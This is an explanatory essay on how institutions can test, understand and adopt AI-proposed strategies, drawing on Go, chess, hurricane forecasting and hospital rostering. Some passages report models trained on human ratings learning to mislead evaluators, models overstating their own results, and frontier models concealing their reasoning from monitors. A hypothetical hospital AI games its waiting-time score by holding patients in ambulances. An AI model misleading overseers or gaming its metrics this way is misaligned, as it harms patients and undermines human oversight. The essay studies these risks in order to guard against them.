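AI reviewers are attractive because they are fast and cheap enough to read every proposal. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared a language model's ratings of business plans from a start-up competition with those of experienced investors and found a positive correlation. This was early evidence that a model could do an initial screening roughly as an investor would. However, the study judged the model against the investors' opinions rather than the companies' later success, so a model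 that had learned the investors' prejudices would also have scored well.

The same researchers tried a use that depends less on the model's judgement. They gave GPT-4 a plan for a business school that had received a billion dollars and wanted to focus on technology, and asked it to argue against the plan. It produced 15 objections, including that the courses might quickly go out of date and that the school could have trouble with accreditation. A person can check objections like these, but not a bare score of six out of ten. Using a model also avoids the problem that employees may hold back criticism of their superiors' plans to protect their careers.

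Relying on scores is riskier when one AI judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. The judge gave credit for wrong answers when it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when it had answered incorrectly. An AI reviewer could therefore wrongly reject a more capable system's best plans, much as professional Go players first rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

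Shared errors can also lead many institutions to make the same mistaken rejection. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms rank the same applicants with language models chosen at random, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen independently. Similarly, if one institution's AI rejects a good strategy, every other institution may reject it too.

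Kim and colleagues recommend correcting for a judge's bias by measuring its errors against known answers, separately for each model it grades. An institution could do this with old plans whose results it knows. A judge tends to share mistakes with related models, so an institution choosing between an AI's plan and a manager's should not let the same AI, or another from the same company, pick the winner. It is safer to use AI reviewers to raise specific objections, which people or programs can then check.

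### Planning an adversarial test

An adversarial test needs attackers, a budget and a rule for what happens when an attack succeeds. The institution should settle all three before the test starts, because once people want the plan to go ahead, they can easily cut the budget or excuse a failure.

The people who attack the plan should gain nothing from its approval and should not be the ones who will repair it. For a hospital's new emergency plan, they might include a nurse, someone who understands the AI, and a manager from another hospital. If there is a simulation, they can also train a program against the plan, as researchers did against KataGo. The attackers should be able to test the plan as often as they like, and the AI too if it will keep making decisions. Military planners are safest assuming that the enemy has a copy of the plan.

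The search for failures should take at least as much effort as a real opponent would make. In Go, successful attacks took between 0.13 and 26 per cent of the computing used to build the program, so a quick search that finds nothing is not very reassuring. A strategy used in a hospital has no opponent, but it can still fail because of flu outbreaks, broken computers or staff who find ways around a rule. The effort put into searching there should depend on how much harm a failure could do.

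The institution can also test the attackers by planting flaws in practice plans. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the real plan has a serious flaw. If the attackers find 80 per cent of the planted flaws and then find nothing wrong with the real plan, that chance falls to about 8 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if they find only 30 per cent of the planted flaws. Both figures are too low if the real flaws in an AI's plan are stranger than the ones people think to plant.

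Almost any plan fails in some situation, so the rule for stopping has to separate serious failures from tolerable ones. Tseng and colleagues ask whether a person would have avoided the mistake, how much computing an attacker needs to find it, and whether the system can overcome it with more thinking time. An institution could adapt those questions. It could also attack its current plan with the same budget it uses to attack the new one, so that it does not reject the new plan for a weakness both share.

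| What the attackers find | What the institution does |
|---|---|
| A failure that could cause serious harm, is likely to occur or easy for an opponent to cause, and would happen too fast for staff to stop | Stops adoption |
| A failure that could cause serious harm but that staff can reliably spot and reverse | Repairs the plan and tests it again before use |
| A failure that the current plan shares and that is no worse in the new one | Records it and continues |
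| A failure that happens only because of a mistake in the simulation | Corrects the simulation and repeats the test |

One confirmed failure should count for more than any number of approvals from AI reviewers. In Go, an opponent who captures a looped group has shown that it was not safe, even if six Go programs agreed that it was.

After a repair, the institution should bring in new attackers, tell them what has changed and give them the full budget again. It should also repeat the old attack to check whether the repair did what its designers intended. But KataGo's repaired versions passed that test and then lost to new attackers, so the decision to adopt should depend on the results of the new attack.

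## Getting an explanation that reviewers can test

A plan can survive every attack without anyone knowing why it works, and that makes the plan hard to adapt when conditions change. A good explanation would help. But Hill and Blair, who proposed checking AI plans against each other, expect the most creative plans to be the hardest to understand. If they are right, an institution that adopts only the plans it understands will turn down some of the best ones.

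Games are a good place to test this claim because programs have found strategies in them that experts had missed, and researchers can measure how much people learned from those strategies.

### What Go players learned, and when

After AlphaGo's win in March 2016, professionals could study its moves but could not use the program. In May 2017 DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, but players still had to guess at the reasons for its moves and often argued about them. In October 2017 an open program called Leela Zero came out, and teaching tools such as Lizzie followed. A player could now enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. The player could also try a different move and see how the program would respond.

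Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the time between the two events to find out which kind of information helped. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020, and scored each with a measure they call the Human-AI Gap:

$$\Delta_k = V(\text{position after the program's move}) - V(\text{position after the player's move})$$

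Here $V$ is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. Suppose the program gives Black a 54 per cent chance after the move it would have chosen, and 50.5 per cent after the move Black played. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, about the average in the data. If Black had played the program's move, the gap would have been zero.

The gap hardly changed while players could see only AlphaGo's moves. It narrowed markedly after the open programs appeared, but only over roughly the first 50 moves of a game. Between moves 51 and 140, where the fighting is most complicated, the players got no closer to the program.

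South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players who were serving when the programs appeared had little time for Go and no computer powerful enough to run them, and their gap did not change significantly. Relative to this group, players with access improved by 0.28 percentage points per move once the open programs were out. While only AlphaGo's moves were public, the difference was 0.08 points, which could easily be chance.

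The estimate for the AlphaGo period is too imprecise to rule out an improvement as large as the later one, which limits what this comparison can show. Serving players also had less time to practise Go of any kind. To check whether this affected their play, Shin and colleagues looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found that service alone had no significant effect on their moves.

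The open programs gave players more examples as well as reasons. A player could analyze every position from a lost game, whereas AlphaGo had left a limited set of games, few relevant to any particular mistake. The improvement may therefore have come as much from the number of examples as from seeing how the program evaluated them. Either way, players learned most when they could choose which positions to analyze with a program.

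Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement among 1,242 professionals. They dated the change from February 2017, when an earlier open program called Leela came out. Before then, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice, and afterwards this gap shrank by 30.5 per cent. Much of the gain came from avoiding serious mistakes. Players made fewer moves that cut their chance of winning by ten points or more, and the worst mistake in each game lowered that chance by four to seven points less than before. Younger players gained more than older ones, so an institution shouldn't assume that its most senior reviewers will learn fastest from such a tool.

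### Copying or understanding

A player can also narrow the gap by copying the program's moves. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online tournament match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves of that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other professional matches. The measure picked up the cheating, but the result also shows that someone can play like the program without understanding the moves.

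Professionals might have done something similar by memorising the program's moves at home. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had been fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the change, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse.

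Memorised moves cannot account for all of this. About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved as well. Play also got better between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence by move 21. Players responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. The researchers also added 600,000 AI moves to the historical record, so that repeating them would not count as novel, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

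However, Go players memorize local patterns and can use a familiar corner pattern even when the full board position is new. The tests therefore show that players did more than recite long sequences, but not how well they understood why the new moves worked.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to directly teach people the ideas of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The work later appeared in the journal PNAS. AlphaZero's ideas aren't listed anywhere, so the researchers had to look for them in the numbers its network computes for each position.

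They started from positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these probably involved something that the program had learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search compares the line of play it prefers with worse ones. The researchers looked for a pattern $v$ in the network's numbers that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of a worse one:

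$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the network's numbers $t$ steps into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ for those in the worse line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the total size of the entries in $v$, keeps the pattern simple. The researchers treated each pattern as a possible concept, an idea that could motivate a plan. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

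Most of these concepts were useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns in positions from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns in positions from human games. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts.

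Four of the world's best players took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published scores are anonymous percentages, but readers can calculate the number of correct answers from them.

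| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0 per cent) | 5 of 12 (42 per cent) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33 per cent) | 7 of 12 (58 per cent) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25 per cent) | 5 of 12 (42 per cent) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38 per cent) | 7 of 16 (44 per cent) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakened Black's king, so in one line of play White could give up the queen, normally the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". Anyone can test this explanation by putting the pawn back on its original square and playing out the moves.

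The scores are much weaker evidence than the example. For three of the players, one more correct answer adds eight percentage points, and the fourth improved by only one answer. The later puzzles may also have been easier. A control group that spent the same time on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games could have shown whether the concepts helped or the players simply got used to the program's style. The researchers used such a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and random positions helped it much less, but they had no control group for the human players.

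An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so grandmasters who found a different but equally good move got no credit. Some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so they may have understood the idea without trusting it. Someone who had only learned to predict AlphaZero's moves could have scored well.

These studies don't support the claim that creative strategies must be hard to understand. Professionals learned to play better in positions they had never seen, and at least some of AlphaZero's odd plans made sense to grandmasters once they saw the sequences of moves. But nobody tried to teach the grandmasters the concepts that the selection removed, and Go players made no progress in the complicated middle of the game. How many parts of a plan interact may limit understanding more than how original the plan is. The players also had years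 to learn, while Hill and Blair were thinking of a commander in battle, who can't use an explanation that takes a month to absorb.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

A Go player who doubts a program's move can play on and see what happens. Most explanations from language models are just text, which can persuade a reader without providing anything to check.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 health equity projects. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject each project, and some also saw a written reason for it. GPT-4 produced the reasons in the same way as any other text, so they were plausible arguments for its recommendations and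 not a record of how it had reached them.

Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject a project. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a matter of opinion, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they also saw its reasons. On matters of fact, the reasons made no significant difference, perhaps because screeners could check the application. Experts were as easily swayed as the other screeners.

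*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports results from a newer version of the research. Judged against an expert panel, the screeners' decisions improved when GPT-4 gave only a recommendation, but not when it also gave reasons. The reasons made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4 when it wrongly recommended rejection, so they turned down more projects that the panel would have kept. Lane and colleagues warn in another version of the work, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, that unconventional projects with high potential may suffer most.

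How often reviewers follow an AI's advice is a poor measure of whether its explanations help them. In an invented example, an AI gives advice on 100 proposals, and 80 of its recommendations are right.

| What reviewers see | Wrong advice they overrule (of 20) | Right advice they overrule (of 80) | Times they follow the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 12 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
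| Advice with a persuasive story | 4 | 4 | 92 | 80 |
| Advice with reasons they can check | 16 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

Reviewers agree with recommendations most often, and decide correctly least often, when the explanation is a persuasive story. Giving them reasons they can check doesn't change how often they agree, but they overrule more of the wrong recommendations and fewer of the right ones. An institution can measure these effects by including proposals whose merits it already knows.

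The experiment in MIT Solve's competition is a limited guide to vetting strategies. The panel's opinion may have been wrong, especially about unusual projects, and GPT-4 is now an old model. It was also judging other people's ideas instead of defending its own plan. Its reasons were most persuasive when they favored rejection, which may come more naturally to a cautious reviewer than taking a risk. An AI's case for its own plan might therefore be less persuasive, or newer models might argue well enough to make up for this. Dropping AI advice altogether would also mean losing its benefits. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that its screening tool halved the time needed to screen more than 2,900 applications in 2025 without lowering quality, and that novices benefited most from AI help.

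Training a model on human approval can make its explanations more misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to produce answers that people rated highly. The models became better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the tasks. The developers had not asked for persuasion, but persuading evaluators was an easy way to earn high ratings.

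AI-written accounts of AI work are still unreliable. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), found that two models overstated their results when they wrote up attempts to invent a new training method. Reviewers also cannot count on reading a model's working notes. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

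### When people check and when they don't

People often don't check an AI's reasoning even when they could. In experiments with logic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, people with access to a chatbot accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* distinguishes this from using a calculator, where people hand over part of the work but keep control of the reasoning.

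People sometimes accept an AI's answer without checking its explanation, partly because checking takes effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as much work as reading the passage, so people just accepted the summary. Vasconcelos, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they rarely make the answer easier to verify.

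An explanation can draw attention away from the plan. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on a nursing roster. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the roster. They liked having it, but it did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Three people never noticed it, and two found it too wordy. The explanation may not have harmed their decisions, but it took the place of the check of the roster a hospital would want its managers to make.

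People can also mistake an explanation for new evidence. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour, 2026) reports on MIT research showing that decisions can get worse when a person and an AI see the same evidence, because the person treats the AI's view as an independent second opinion. Suppose a manager already thinks evenings are the problem because of last winter's waiting times. If the AI recommends more evening staff because of the same waiting times, the manager may feel more certain despite having no new evidence.

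Explanations can still be useful. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people undervalued explanations even when these gave them new information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan also ran an experiment in which people used an AI's predictions of who would repay a loan. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down women or non-White borrowers, people were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An institution that wants its reviewers to find problems should make sure that finding them doesn't reduce the reviewers' pay or otherwise count against them.

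### A story about a plan and a model of it

Reviewers can test an explanation of a plan if it lets them change something and see what would happen. The Go players who improved had this kind of explanation, and so did anyone who put the pawn back in AlphaZero's puzzle. Screeners in the MIT Solve competition had only an account of why a plan should work.

The hospital AI that shortens recorded waits by holding patients in ambulances might explain that its plan matches the flow of patients to the number of free doctors. That would be true and sound sensible. With a model of the department, the managers could ask their own questions instead of relying on the AI's explanation. The waiting times in this example are invented.

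| What the managers ask for | Current system | AI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wait from registration on a normal evening | 45 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Wait from registration with one nurse absent | 60 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Wait from arrival on a normal evening | 50 minutes | 80 minutes |

The first two answers make the plan look excellent. The third reveals the trick, which is that patients now wait an hour before anyone registers them. The managers can find this without suspecting the AI of anything if they ask about something they care about that the score left out.

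As with the Go tools, reviewers should be able to see the alternatives the AI considered, its forecast for each, what it expects to happen next, and the result of any change they want to try. The forecasts need to be specific enough for someone else to check. For example, the AI could forecast the average wait with two nurses absent, and staff could compare that figure with the records of a day when two nurses were absent. This would be more useful than a chatbot that answers every "what if" with a fluent paragraph that staff can't test.

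A model can also be wrong. KataGo misjudged looped groups of stones, so a player who asked it about one would have got a precise but mistaken answer. If the AI that wrote the plan also answers reviewers' questions, they should check some of its answers against past records or a separately built simulation, especially any forecasts that surprise them.

Some plans have no usable model. Nobody can simulate a merger as accurately as a game of Go. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that when a system only gives recommendations, experts tend to rely on their own judgement and novices rely too much on the machine. It argues for systems that help people examine their own hypotheses. For a merger, the directors could list the outcomes they think possible and have the AI give the evidence for and against each. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent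 judgment*, the researchers who worked with MIT Solve suggest something similar for screening, with the reasons for accepting a proposal shown beside the reasons for rejecting it. This is still only text, but one fluent argument is less likely to settle the matter, and the directors can look up each piece of evidence.

### Testing whether the explanation worked

Reviewers who say they understand a plan may only have liked the explanation. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) faced this problem with written instructions that an AI had derived from good decision strategies. The instructions improved people's decisions, but people may have understood the strategy or simply followed the instructions. Following them is enough as long as every case resembles the instructions, but staff who have to adapt a plan when something goes wrong need to understand the strategy.

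An institution could test whether an explanation gives reviewers insight by adapting the experiment with the grandmasters and adding the control group it lacked. It would write 20 new cases, such as a broken scanner or a sudden rush of injured patients, and ask reviewers to predict what would happen under the plan in each. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would first spend an hour with the explanation, while the other half spent the hour reading the plan itself. The institution would check the predictions against records or a separate simulation, so that nobody could score well just by guessing what the AI would say. The explanation would have taught reviewers something if the first group averaged 15 correct predictions and the second averaged nine, but not if both averaged nine, however much the reviewers liked it.

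The cases should include a few in which the plan fails. Reviewers who can predict only its successes have learned to trust it but will not know when to stop using it.

An institution may still use a plan that nobody can predict, if the plan has done well in other tests and staff can easily undo it. But the institution should test the plan again after even a small change, because nobody knows which parts make it work.

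## Putting a strategy into use in stages

After all the reviews and tests, an institution may still have a plan that is probably bad but could be very good. Suppose a hospital's plan has a one-in-three chance of being good, like the proposals that passed the simulation in the earlier example. A good plan gains 100 points and a bad one loses 200, so adopting it everywhere at once loses 100 points on average. If the hospital first tries the plan on a tenth of its patients and drops it if it turns out to be bad, a bad plan loses only 20 points, and the average becomes a gain of 20. This assumes that the trial reliably exposes a bad plan and that delaying a good one loses little.

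Staged adoption means putting a strategy into use step by step, with conditions for continuing or turning back. The hospital should set these conditions before it starts, as with an adversarial test.

### Four stages for a hospital roster

The table shows how a hospital might adopt an AI's new roster. The thresholds are invented.

| Stage | Measure | Condition for going on | Condition for withdrawal |
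|---|---|---|---|
| Running beside the old method: staff work the old roster while the AI draws up its own | Share of the AI's rosters that staff could have worked; accuracy of its forecasts of waits | 95 per cent workable over four weeks, and forecasts as good as the managers' | An unsafe roster that gets past the hospital's checks |
| Limited use: staff work the AI's roster on days chosen at random | Average wait from arrival; serious incidents | Waits at least 5 minutes shorter after 35 days on each roster | A serious incident that investigators trace to the roster |
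| Wider use: nine days in ten | The same, plus resignations | Waits still at least 5 minutes shorter after six months | No gain for three months, or a sharp rise in resignations |
| Yearly review | All of these, plus a drill on the old roster | The gain persists and staff pass the drill | Patients or staffing have changed so much that the trials no longer apply |

Institutions learn less from testing an AI's plan alongside the old method than from testing a forecast that way. A storm takes the same path whichever forecast an agency publishes, so the agency can check the accuracy of a forecast that nobody used. But a hospital roster affects patients only when staff work it. Before then, the hospital can learn whether the new roster is workable and whether the AI predicts waiting times well under the old one, but not whether the new roster shortens waits.

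The 5-minute threshold is a compromise between false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose the daily average wait varies with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. After 35 days on each roster, a new roster that makes no difference has about an 8 per cent chance of looking 5 minutes better and being falsely accepted. A roster that saves 10 minutes has about the same chance of missing the threshold and being falsely rejected. To test for a 5-minute saving with the same reliability, the hospital would need four times as many days.

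Staff should stop using the strategy at once after a serious incident, but managers should judge its average results only on dates fixed in advance. A manager who checks every morning and gives up after the first bad week will abandon many good strategies because of random variation. Someone who did not advocate for the strategy should have the power to stop it.

### Scoring an AI beside the official forecast

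The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has published unusually full results for a Google DeepMind AI system that ran alongside its established method. The system forecasts storms and does not propose strategies such as evacuations. It is also easier to judge than a strategy, because forecasters can see within days what the storm did, and the forecast does not affect the storm.

According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) tested AI forecasting models with its partners before using any of them for operational decisions. During the 2025 season, forecasters began to consult them alongside the older, physics-based models, but people still wrote the official forecast.

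*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The table gives average errors for 2025, in nautical miles (about 1.85 kilometres each) for position and knots for wind speed.

| What forecasters predicted | Official error | DeepMind error | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, three days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic position, five days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
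| Eastern Pacific position, three days ahead | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific position, five days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |
| Atlantic wind speed, three days ahead | 14.6 | 14.6 | 104 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, three days ahead | 10.5 | 12.9 | 87 |

Five-day position results from the Atlantic alone favored keeping the old method, while those from the Pacific alone favored switching. Neither set of results was strong evidence, because the NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so 59 forecasts come from a handful of storms and tend to share their errors.

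Cangialosi and colleagues used two rules that any institution could copy. They compared methods only on cases where every method had produced a forecast, so that no method could score better by missing the difficult storms. They also left out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time, since forecasters can't rely on a tool that is often unavailable.

They also scored a simple statistical baseline, which uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the state of the atmosphere. Its average error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast's error was 72 per cent lower, and the error of DeepMind's model was 77 per cent lower. The baseline shows whether a season was easy to forecast. It also remains a useful comparison once an AI is in service, because AI doesn't affect it. Official forecasters could consult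 DeepMind's model, so their forecast no longer shows how well they would do without AI.

In the Q&A, Hogsett says that the official forecast beats any individual model, but the 2025 figures contradict this at several ranges. The gap had widened by 6 September 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model's five-day position forecasts were by then up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones, while its wind-speed forecasts were about as accurate.

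Emergency managers need steady forecasts as well as accurate ones. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its forecasts shifted back and forth while the official ones moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. If average error had been its only condition for moving to the next stage, the NHC would have missed how unsteady the model's forecasts were.

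Another AI model shows why the choice of measure matters. In 2025 the European forecasting centre's AI predicted storm positions better than the centre's physics-based model but had no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. A repair that works on old storms has passed only a simulation, so the repaired model should go back to running beside the old method.

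### Rules that engineers could read

Google went further with a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. Google's data centres constantly assign computing jobs to machines. If a job uses up a machine's memory while half its processors are idle, the idle half goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

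$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. A machine on which the job would take 20 per cent of each scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10 per cent of the processing power and 40 per cent of the memory scores −4.75, so the scheduler chooses the first. An engineer can see why, because the formula's two fractions have the smallest sum when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and taking equal shares keeps the machine's remaining resources in balance.

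Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that engineers had tried AlphaEvolve's rule in a simulator built from past workloads, checked it on recent workloads that the system had not seen, and then introduced it across the company. Later measurements matched the simulator's results. By the time of the report, the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. These are the developer's own figures, but Google also pays for the machines and would not benefit from misjudging the savings.

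The engineers had also considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They preferred the readable rule because people could understand it, find its faults and predict its behavior, and because it was easier to install. The rule also performed better, so the case does not show how much performance Google would have given up for readability. The rule was fairly safe to try because it only ranked machines that the existing scheduler had already found able to run the job. A bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

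People outside DeepMind had a part in deciding whether to adopt sorting routines invented by AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system. AlphaDev built the routines one machine instruction at a time, treating the task as a game. Its routine for sorting three items used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five items used 42 instead of 46. DeepMind translated the routines into C++, a common programming language, and the volunteers and company engineers who maintain a widely used public library for that language accepted them. DeepMind reported in 2023 that sorting was up to 70 per cent faster for short lists and about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

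The maintainers had little reason to fear a hidden failure. Such a routine only compares and moves items, so its result depends only on their order. Five items have 541 possible orders, counting ties, and a program can test them all. Restoring the old code would also be easy, although programs already built with the new code would keep it until someone rebuilt them.

### Plans that cannot be staged

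Some strategies cannot be tried on a small scale first. A company cannot merge with a tenth of a rival and then decide whether to continue. Other strategies can be tried this way, but they lose their value once opponents have seen them. If Van Riper had tried his opening strike in the Millennium Challenge war game on a single ship, the rest of the fleet would have been ready. A sealed bid in an auction has the same problem, as does an attack on encryption that works only until the victim changes the system.

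In the magazine article *AI as strategist*, the economist Gans notes that strategy is most valuable when decisions are irreversible, interdependent and highly ambiguous. These decisions are also the hardest to carry out in stages, so institutions may have to rely most on evidence from before adoption for the AI proposals that matter most.

An institution can still try out some parts of a strategy in stages. A company can run a joint project before a merger, and an army can rehearse an attack in exercises like the DASH trials and test its supply arrangements separately. But the whole strategy may fail even if each part succeeds on its own. Planners can also prefer a version they can back out of, even if its forecast is a little worse.

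An institution that can do none of this should require a higher chance that the strategy is good before it starts. With the gains and losses given at the beginning of this section, a plan with a one-in-three chance of being good was worth pursuing if the hospital could try it first. If the hospital could use the plan only once, the chance would have to exceed two in three.

### How a machine's strategy spreads among people

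Once a strategy is in use, people have to learn it from each other, and later staff may never have dealt with the AI that invented it. Go professionals learned from AI programs, but there was no Go world without AI to compare them with. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) created such a comparison with 1,155 people recruited online in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*.

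The researchers set up 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all players in later generations were human.

Players made ten moves through a network of points, and each link between points paid between −50 and 400. They could see only the links from points they had already visited. A player who avoided losses could take links worth 200 and earn up to 2,000 in total. The links worth 400 lay beyond at least three links that each cost 50, so the best possible result was

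$$3\times(-50)+7\times400=2{,}650$$

The machines learned to take the early losses by reinforcement learning over 20,000 practice runs, which took about five minutes. People in the first generation practised on six networks.

Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network alone. They knew that some of the players they could choose might be machines, but not which. Afterwards they solved four new networks, and the next generation learned from those solutions. No player met the same network twice, so memorising a route would not have helped.

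People almost never found the strategy on their own. None of the 195 people in the first generation did, and only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations did, and four others learned it afterward. People learned the strategy in all 15 populations that started with machines. In nine of these, at least some people in every later generation used it. In the other six it died out, although it was still the better strategy.

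By the final generation, nobody had learned directly from a machine for three generations, but people in the populations that had started with machines still scored about 229 points more on average than those in the all-human ones. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them, depending on the generation, described in writing the idea of accepting losses. They applied this idea to networks they had never seen, so many had evidently understood it.

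Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine can lastingly change how people solve a problem if its strategy meets three conditions:

- **It is hard to discover.** In pilot studies, people found simple strategies on their own, so the machines had nothing to add.
- **People can learn it and pass it on.** Strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too difficult for the pilot participants.
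- **It is visibly better.** In a computer simulation of the same process, good strategies failed to spread when scores were very noisy or when learners paid too little attention to them.

The researchers adjusted the task until it met these conditions, so nine out of 15 is not an estimate of how often people will keep an AI's strategy in other settings. A hospital plan may take years to show its value, and staff may be unable to separate its effect from that of a mild winter.

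The way the strategy spread is also a warning about copying whoever scores highest. Players chose to learn from the top scorer available to them 86.7 per cent of the time. In the first generation of learners, only one of the 56 possible selections of five players contained no machine, so nearly everyone could choose a machine, and 90 per cent did. Copying the top scorer worked here because the score was exactly what the players wanted. The researchers had also removed the roughly 9 per cent of networks on which a simple rule of avoiding losses beat a simple rule of seeking them.

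A bad strategy could spread in the same way if the score is misleading. Suppose ten hospitals publish waiting times measured from registration, and one cuts its time from 45 minutes to 20 by holding patients in ambulances before registering them. Managers who copy the top-scoring hospital will copy this practice, and some will sincerely explain why it works. The experiment did not test a misleading score, but its participants had no other information that could have protected them from one. Hospitals could reduce the risk by also publishing the wait from arrival and by visiting the leading department before imitating it.

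### Following a plan without understanding it

The players in that experiment could ignore a strategy that made no sense to them, but a nurse or a soldier may be ordered to carry out an AI's plan. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025), the formal paper behind the magazine article, models this situation. The paper is theoretical, with no data, and assumes an AI much more capable than those of early 2025.

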